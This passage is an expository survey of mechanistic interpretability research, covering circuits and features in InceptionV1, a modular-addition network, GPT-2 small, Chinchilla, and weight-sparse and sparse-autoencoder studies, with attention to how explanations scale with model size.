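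Weak activations are harder to explain. The neuron that Cammarata studied most closely is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the team weighted each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and many of the supposedly unrelated images did contain faint curves. These neurons detect curves, but not robustly, since the team also found from the drawings that barely visible changes could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

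### Reading the weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The connection from one neuron in layer 3a to a curve detector in layer 3b is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier neuron responds to.

Some neurons in layer 3a are simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that when one of these has the same orientation as the detector in 3b, the large positive weights connecting them lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The 3b neuron is therefore active when the 3a neuron detects a piece of curve at each point along that curve. Detectors in 3a with the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points and suppress the 3b neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so explaining one curve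 detector largely explains the whole family.

Circuits deeper in the network combine more recognisable features. A car detector has positive weights for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that run through three layers and inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. This surprised the team, because a cruder network could have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

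Researchers can test such readings by changing the weights. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, report that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding test, in which the researchers wrote a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations, but lacked their tolerance of colour and texture. The circuit involves around 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network.

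### How much of InceptionV1 the team explained

In the same slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. Early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons and about a tenth of the network's parameters. If coverage means the share of neurons understood, about 850 of the 3,000 are in those layers, and the other 2,150 are roughly a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network.

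"Quite well" also ranges from neurons that received their own article to neurons that someone had looked at for a few minutes. The project produced descriptions of several circuits and a partial inventory of features, but no account of the whole network. In his slides, Olah lists fully understanding one network as an open challenge and adds that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network.

Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. The car circuit shows how such neurons arise. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, presumably to save neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can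 usually distinguish them.

The early layers were also less fully catalogued than the 80% figure suggests. The curve detectors in 3b don't cover every orientation, and Cammarata and colleagues partly explained the gaps by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps and weren't visible in any individual neuron. A nearly complete catalogue of neurons can therefore leave out many features. In 2026 researchers retrained and reinterpreted the network again.

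### Why the superposition networks were so small

Nobody has a list of the features that InceptionV1 really uses, so the claim that its neurons mix features is hard to check. *Toy Models of Superposition* got around this by inventing the features. If $x$ holds one number per feature, its simplest networks compute

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} W x + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, $W$ has 10 entries and $b$ has 5, so the network has 15 parameters. The researchers choose how important each feature is and how often it occurs. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and all five directions can be plotted in two dimensions. When features are sparse, the plot shows a pentagon. In a network with thousands of dimensions and unknown features, researchers would have nothing to compare the directions with.

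In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explained that toy networks with more dimensions arranged their features as the corners of regular or uniform polyhedra, and that some could compute with features that remained in superposition. He suggested thinking of a real network as a larger, sparser one folded into too few neurons.

Olah called the evidence for superposition in large models suggestive. He also thought transformers have much more superposition than vision models. If so, the neuron-by-neuron method that worked for part of InceptionV1 would work less well on transformers, the models that were growing fastest. He regarded this as a safety problem too, because an undiscovered feature could produce unexpected behaviour.

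### An almost complete account of modular addition

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has about 226,000 parameters, a thirtieth as many as InceptionV1. When they published their analysis in January 2023, PaLM was 2.4 million times as large. The network's small size let them explain nearly everything it does.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again at zero after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where

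$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and $k$ is one of five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding stores the sine and cosine of each angle. For $k = 14$, the number 55 corresponds to an angle of 293 degrees and 71 to 287 degrees, leaving out full turns.

The attention heads and MLP then add the angles. They do so without ever having the angles themselves, by multiplying sines and cosines. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ the angle for $b$, then

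$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

In the example, the result is an angle of 220 degrees, which is also the angle for 13.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by how close its angle, $\gamma$, is to that of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

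$\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed numbers in the output weights, so this step needs only a matrix multiplication. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. At $k = 14$, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, 13. The angles for 21 and 13 are fairly close at 41 and 42, but they are 172 degrees apart at 35 and 115 degrees apart at 52. With equal weights, the five scores for 21 add up to about 1.4, against 5 for 13.

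If this description is right, replacing parts of the network with the ideal formulas should not hurt its performance. Nanda and colleagues began with the matrix that turns neuron activations into scores. It consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. When they kept only the part of the neuron activations along these directions, the loss fell by half, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 ($\ln 113$) from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

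For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing the real activations with these formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

The explanation is still incomplete. The other 79 neurons kept their real activations in that test, and the researchers fitted the formulas to the activations instead of deriving them from the weights. But removing what the algorithm does not explain often improved the network, which suggests that most of the rest is noise and not a second mechanism.

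A full account of the network also made its training easier to follow. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Because the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network would use, they could measure how well earlier versions did with those frequencies alone. They found that the addition circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the jump. The jump came as the network lost its memorised answers under a training penalty on large weights.

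Such a measure could in principle reveal an ability before it shows in a model's behaviour. But the researchers built this one from the completed circuit and applied it retrospectively, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting where this technique has been demonstrated most completely.

### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

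These cases suggest that explanations become less complete as networks grow, but they involve different tasks and methods. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models, including GoogLeNet, using the same method. The models differed in size, architecture, training method and amount of training data.

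The study tested whether people could predict what activates a unit, such as a neuron. Participants saw example images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The examples were photographs in one version and feature visualizations in the other. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, or about 170 per unit.

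No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither more parameters nor more training data helped. With photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Guessing gives 50%, so this is consistent with knowing the answer in 60% of cases and guessing in the rest. Performance fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder. With feature visualizations, the more accurate models may have been harder to interpret.

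The final abstract describes this as "one form of mechanistic interpretability". The test evaluates units one at a time, so if newer models spread their features over more neurons, their units would score badly even if a sparse autoencoder could recover the features. The test also doesn't measure whether people can interpret the weights between units. It is good evidence against the hope that scale alone would make neurons clearer, but weaker evidence about what other methods could achieve.

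Olah had suggested that models become harder, then easier, then harder again to interpret as they grow more capable, as shown in a graph in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are in a "valley of confused abstractions", where they are too weak to represent the right concepts and rely on messy substitutes. Models closer to human ability have clearer concepts, but models far beyond it may use concepts that people don't have.

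Olah later warned against taking the graph too seriously. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition. He based it on a handful of image models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet is easier to understand than the single-hidden-layer classifier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He offered several explanations for this pattern besides confused concepts, including overfitting, different amounts of superposition and peculiarities of vision models.

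The horizontal axis for this sequence has to be capability rather than size, because InceptionV1 is more accurate than AlexNet but much smaller. Zimmermann and colleagues studied models from InceptionV1 upwards and found no further rise. That result fits a curve with its peak near InceptionV1, but it fits a flat line equally well, and the study did not include the simple models that would reveal a valley.

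Language models seem not to follow the curve at its lower end. In an exchange quoted in the post, Neel Nanda objected that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. One commenter suspected that the type of input explains the difference, because tokens and numbers are already discrete, while an image model has to use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Another proposed plotting the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. A tiny transformer would then score low despite being almost fully understood, because it can do so little.

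### What carries over from toy networks

The addition network shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that people can recover from the weights. It also provides a standard of evidence, because replacing a component with its supposed formula is a stricter test than finding a correlation between them. Neither point implies that a large model has a similarly compact explanation. Nanda and colleagues noted that their task needed only one circuit, that larger models have more and bigger circuits, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work.

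A network's task also affects how hard it is to interpret. The one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied also has 512 neurons, but predicting text involves far more features than adding two numbers. Explanations of language models are also harder to check. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs, so they could not miss a rare case. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts alone.

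An explanation may not even carry over to another network trained on the same task. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on modular addition learn one of two algorithms, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). Both algorithms arrange numbers in a circle, but the one they named the Clock adds angles, while the other, the Pizza, uses the numbers differently. Networks of both kinds give the right answers, so researchers can only tell them apart by examining their internals.

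There is better evidence that simple features recur across networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet as well as in InceptionV1. If such recurrence were common, a catalogue of features from small models would save much of the work on larger ones. But they called their evidence anecdotal, and all four networks are image classifiers.

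## Circuits in GPT-2 small and the test on Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters

A language model does far more than the addition network, so researchers studying language models usually picked a single behaviour and looked for the circuit behind it. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the addition network. When they published in November 2022, PaLM was about 4,600 times as large as GPT-2 small.

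### The indirect-object task

The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. A simple algorithm can do this by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. Each of these words is a single token, so all sentences from one template line up token by token.

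Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for Mary minus its score for John before it converts scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 80% accuracy for the model on this task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other token.

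### What the 26 heads do

An attention head computes three short vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position, which means it copies more of the value from there to the current position.

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. In the example sentence, they work as follows.

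| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its score |
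| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" too, but lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads have blurrier attention patterns than the rest. The negative name movers are odd because they work against the right answer. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, which would increase its loss when it is wrong.

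### Tracing the circuit backwards

The team started at the output and worked back towards the input. Patching, which swaps a head's activation, can't separate the head's direct effect from its effect through later heads, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, recording the activations from both. They then ran the original again with one head's output taken from the copy and all the other heads held at their original outputs. Only the direct route from that head to a chosen target could change. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered.

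The researchers first targeted the final scores with this method and found the three name movers, whose attention to Mary averaged 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed name tokens through the heads' weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then targeted the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Targeting the values of those heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and targeting the keys of the induction heads led to the previous-token heads.

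The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurred. The researchers separated the signals by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. A simple formula describes the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. The model then predicted John over Mary almost as strongly as it had predicted the reverse. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference, so the explanation accounts for the size of the effects as well as their direction.

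Induction heads play an unexpected role in this circuit. Researchers already knew that these heads continue repeated patterns: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the score of B after the next A. Here, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". A component's known function can therefore be a poor guide to what it does in another circuit.

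### How the circuit did on its tests

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer on this measure than the whole circuit, which has twice as many heads. The smaller circuit looks worse when the name movers are removed. The full model then loses only 5% of its logit difference, because the backup heads replace them, but the 13-head circuit has no backup heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike.

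The 26-head circuit passed this test when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, almost as large as the entire effect they wanted to explain, and the 13-head circuit did about as badly. These combinations mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern, so they show that something is missing but give little idea of what. The circuit did better on minimality. For each of the 26 heads, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

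The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. Mentioning John again instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

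### How much of GPT-2 small the circuit covers

The circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64, or about 197,000 parameters, so the 26 heads have 5.1 million parameters, about 4% of the model. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head at each token position separately, and most heads in the circuit matter at only one position.

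The analysis leaves out the MLPs, which hold nearly half of the model's parameters. Removing any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the ability, so they must contribute something that the explanation lacks.

Even for these sentences, the circuit explains only how the model chooses between the names. The averages that replaced the other heads came from sentences with the same grammar, so they still carried the information that a name should come next. Nobody has measured how much of GPT-2 small's overall behaviour the circuit explains, but the 15 templates cover only a tiny part of the text the model can continue.

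### Why so much work stayed at this size

GPT-2 small was almost four years old when the circuit was published, and researchers were still using it for the same task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives practical reasons for this choice. The answer is a single token that is easy to score, the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, and researchers can vary names, places and sentence patterns separately. They can also compare their findings with a circuit that others have described.

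Wang and colleagues also had a scientific reason for studying a small model. Biologists study a few model organisms closely because much of what they learn applies to other species, and findings from a thoroughly studied small network might similarly apply to other networks. Their first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, was only partly encouraging. A small set of heads again acted directly on the output, but some of them attended to neither name.

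The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful as a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do interpretability research, includes an answer from GPT-5 that describes the circuit's main classes and lists individual heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, when Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An agent built on such a model could report the right circuit from memory without finding it in the network.

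### Three cases between 1 and 13 billion parameters

Other researchers looked for specific mechanisms in larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) covers 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its main finding, according to Kendiukhov (2025) in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, is that induction heads formed abruptly during training in every model with more than one layer, just as the model became better at using earlier text to predict later text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) traces factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) to middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. Rewriting a fact also worked best there.

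In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price lay between two limits. They found parts of its activations that behave like two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. Swapping these parts between prompts changed the answer as predicted at least 85% of the time, which is also how often Alpaca gets the task right. Two rival algorithms reached only about 72% on the same test.

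### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. It has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, 5,120 in total. If the rumoured size of GPT-4 is right, the largest frontier model of the time was only about 26 times as large as Chinchilla. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they had access to Chinchilla's unreleased weights.

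The Chinchilla study used exam questions with four possible answers, labelled A to D, because smaller models can't handle this format. When the model had to give the letter, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% right, about the same as guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter version got 68%. The smaller model got 32% when the researchers scored it by the text of the answer, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. The study covers only the step from knowing the right answer to naming its letter.

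The final scores in a transformer are, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of contributions from all heads and MLPs, so the researchers could compute every component's direct effect on the four letters from ordinary runs. Over 128 questions, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test these 45, the team took their activations from a question whose answer was, say, C and inserted them into the model's run on another question. The model then mostly answered C.

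The 32 heads fell roughly into four groups:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer.
- Uniform heads attend to all four letters about equally.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that is already there.

The MLPs were specialised too, and most favoured one or two letters. Chinchilla's good performance depends partly on components, such as single-letter heads, that can't solve the task by themselves.

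The correct-letter heads copy the letter of the right answer to the output. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and each letter comes before its answer text, so the vector at "C" can't contain any information about the text of answer C. The researchers concluded that the model probably decides which answer is right first and then looks up its letter. Other heads, which they called content gatherers, carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads use this information in their queries to find the matching letter. The researchers did not verify every connection in this account.

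### Where the explanation of Chinchilla broke down

The researchers also studied what information the correct-letter heads use. They found that three dimensions were enough to represent the differences among the queries and keys without hurting performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for a given answer point towards its corner.

The heads apparently use a mixture of position in the list and the identity of the letters, though the researchers could not say exactly what the mixture is. If the dimensions encoded only position ("first item in the list", "second item" and so on), the heads should work equally well with other labels. The three-dimensional version still worked when the team changed the punctuation or removed the introduction to the question, but it recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capital letters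 replaced A to D. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers wrote the heads' operation as six lines of pseudocode, but warned that the variable names were only approximately right.

In the Chinchilla study, the researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the strongest direct effects had much weaker total effects. They used only six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well. They barely examined the earlier part of the circuit, whereas the GPT-2 analysis had followed the information from the names to the output.

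The study is good evidence that researchers can locate important components in a model of this size with the same tools. It is weaker evidence that size makes components harder to understand, because Lieberum and colleagues checked their interpretation on altered prompts more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and a circuit in a small model might have failed the same test. They couldn't do a comparable analysis of a smaller model because the smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't perform the task.

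### What automated circuit discovery changes

Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work very labour-intensive, and Kendiukhov still described circuit discovery that way two years later. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. They then decide what to treat as the parts of the model, such as heads or single neurons. Finally, they remove connections between the parts until only the necessary ones remain.

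Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It works backwards from the output, one connection at a time, and replaces each connection's signal with the one from a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour. If the output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, every head in the ACDC circuit shown in the paper is also in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

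But the method was not robust. Its results depended on the replacement prompts and the measure of success, and in one case on the order in which it tried the connections. On two small artificial networks with known algorithms, it did poorly until the researchers replaced signals with zeros, and then it found the right circuit. Judging an algorithm against circuits found by hand is also risky, because the indirect-object circuit is incomplete and an algorithm that found the missing parts would score worse for it.

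The computing required is a further obstacle in large models, since ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Chinchilla has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 600 times as much computing. If the number of connections grows with the square of the number of heads, Chinchilla has about 40 million connections, and the whole search would take about 750,000 times as much computing as in GPT-2 small.

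Later methods need less computation. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, mention one that was applied to a model with 13 billion parameters and works by learning which connections to keep. Their own method, CircuitLasso, records activations during ordinary runs and uses regression to find which components best predict which later ones. On a benchmark of mostly artificial circuits, it matched the accuracy of methods based on interventions with a fraction of the computation, and the researchers used it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. It needs less computation because it skips the interventions, but these are the best evidence that a connection has an effect. The researchers therefore describe the result as a map of dependencies and don't claim to measure the causal effect of each connection.

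Automation can take over the months of patching, but researchers still have to choose a behaviour that can be scored and work out what each remaining part does. In Chinchilla, they had the most trouble working out what the parts did.

### Whether architecture matters more than size

The Chinchilla study involved one large model, so it couldn't separate the effect of size from that of design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared six models from two families and concluded that the design of the attention heads matters more than the number of parameters.

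In the three Pythia models, every head has its own query, key and value. In the three Qwen2.5 models, groups of six or seven query heads share one key and value, which saves memory. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, from most to least important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. A low count means the ability depends on a few heads. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, continuing repeated sequences of random tokens (which requires induction heads) and recalling simple facts.

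| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ greatly, and neither shows a consistent trend with size. These results support the second half of the title, at least up to 7 billion parameters. They also suggest that an ability does not always spread over more heads as a model grows.

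The first half of the title has much less support. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models with and without shared keys and values could isolate the cause. The counts are also not quite comparable. Removing one shared head in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads, and that model has only 56 shared heads, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 separate ones. This makes low counts more likely in Qwen2.5, although it is unlikely to explain a 50 to 1 difference.

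A low count may not indicate a compact circuit either. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first attention layer. A head whose removal breaks two unrelated tasks may supply something the whole model depends on. Venkatesh removed random heads as a control and found no damage, but those heads were in the middle layers. A better check would be to remove the first-layer head and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

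The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Its table lists one removal for facts, as above, but its text gives eight and describes the drop from eight to one as a sudden change above a critical size. The count depends on model size if the text is correct, but not if the table is.

A controlled version of this experiment would be useful because many recent models share keys and values. Even a clear result would show only where an ability is located. The heads in Chinchilla were also fairly easy to find.

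### Training models to have simpler circuits

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which studied models that were small even by the standards of 2019. They argued that ordinary models are hard to interpret because each neuron connects to thousands of others, so they trained new models with very few connections instead of looking for better ways to interpret ordinary ones.

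The researchers train models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. The typical model has 8 layers and vectors 2,048 numbers long, which makes about 400 million weights if its MLPs have the usual width. At the highest sparsity, only about 400,000 of these would be nonzero, so the size of such a model depends heavily on whether one counts all the weights or only the nonzero ones.

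The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do each task well. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The parts were single neurons and single channels within a head, much smaller than those in the earlier studies, such as the entire heads Wang and colleagues had used.

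One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

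With everything else held at its average, these parts still perform the task, and without them the model does badly.

Another circuit checks whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Like the repeated Mary in GPT-2 small, this was a prediction about new inputs, but it also held for ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analysed.

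*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison.

### What sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They also could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

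Human labour also remained a limit. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The circuits are unusually complete, but OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

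In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) wrote that the main goal was to produce a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. He thought this could greatly help in developing a general theory of how such systems think. In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

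They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones by training a 4-layer sparse model alongside a 4-layer ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations. Researchers who wanted to study commercial models mostly left out the sparse model and trained only the autoencoder, which gave them features but no ready-made circuits connecting those features.

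## Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The autoencoder method is older than OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that applied it to a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was selling at the time. OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in June 2024.

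The one-layer model that this work started from was tiny. If its vectors are 128 numbers long, a quarter of its neuron count as is usual, its layer has about 197,000 parameters, the same as the layer of the addition network. Converting a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to vectors and back would take another 13 million parameters, which would make the whole model about a ninth of the size of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 is more than 100,000 times as large as the one-layer model, if the rumours about its size are right.

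### What the one-layer model showed

To measure how much of the layer their features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They compared the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, the first increase was 21% of the second, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. A dictionary of 131,072 features with a low sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%. The researchers advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percent would take more features than the last.

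They also checked whether the features came from the model or just from patterns in the text. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary, many of its features each responded to a single token, and most of the others made no sense. A second model, trained from a different random start, had features much like the first one's. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, who was not on the team, replicated the main results on another one-layer model. But more than half of his features were hardly ever active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

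The number of features depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096, three did: one mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes into readable text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. They called this feature splitting. Because of it, small dictionaries are useful as summaries of larger ones, but a count of features is weak evidence of how many a model "really" has.

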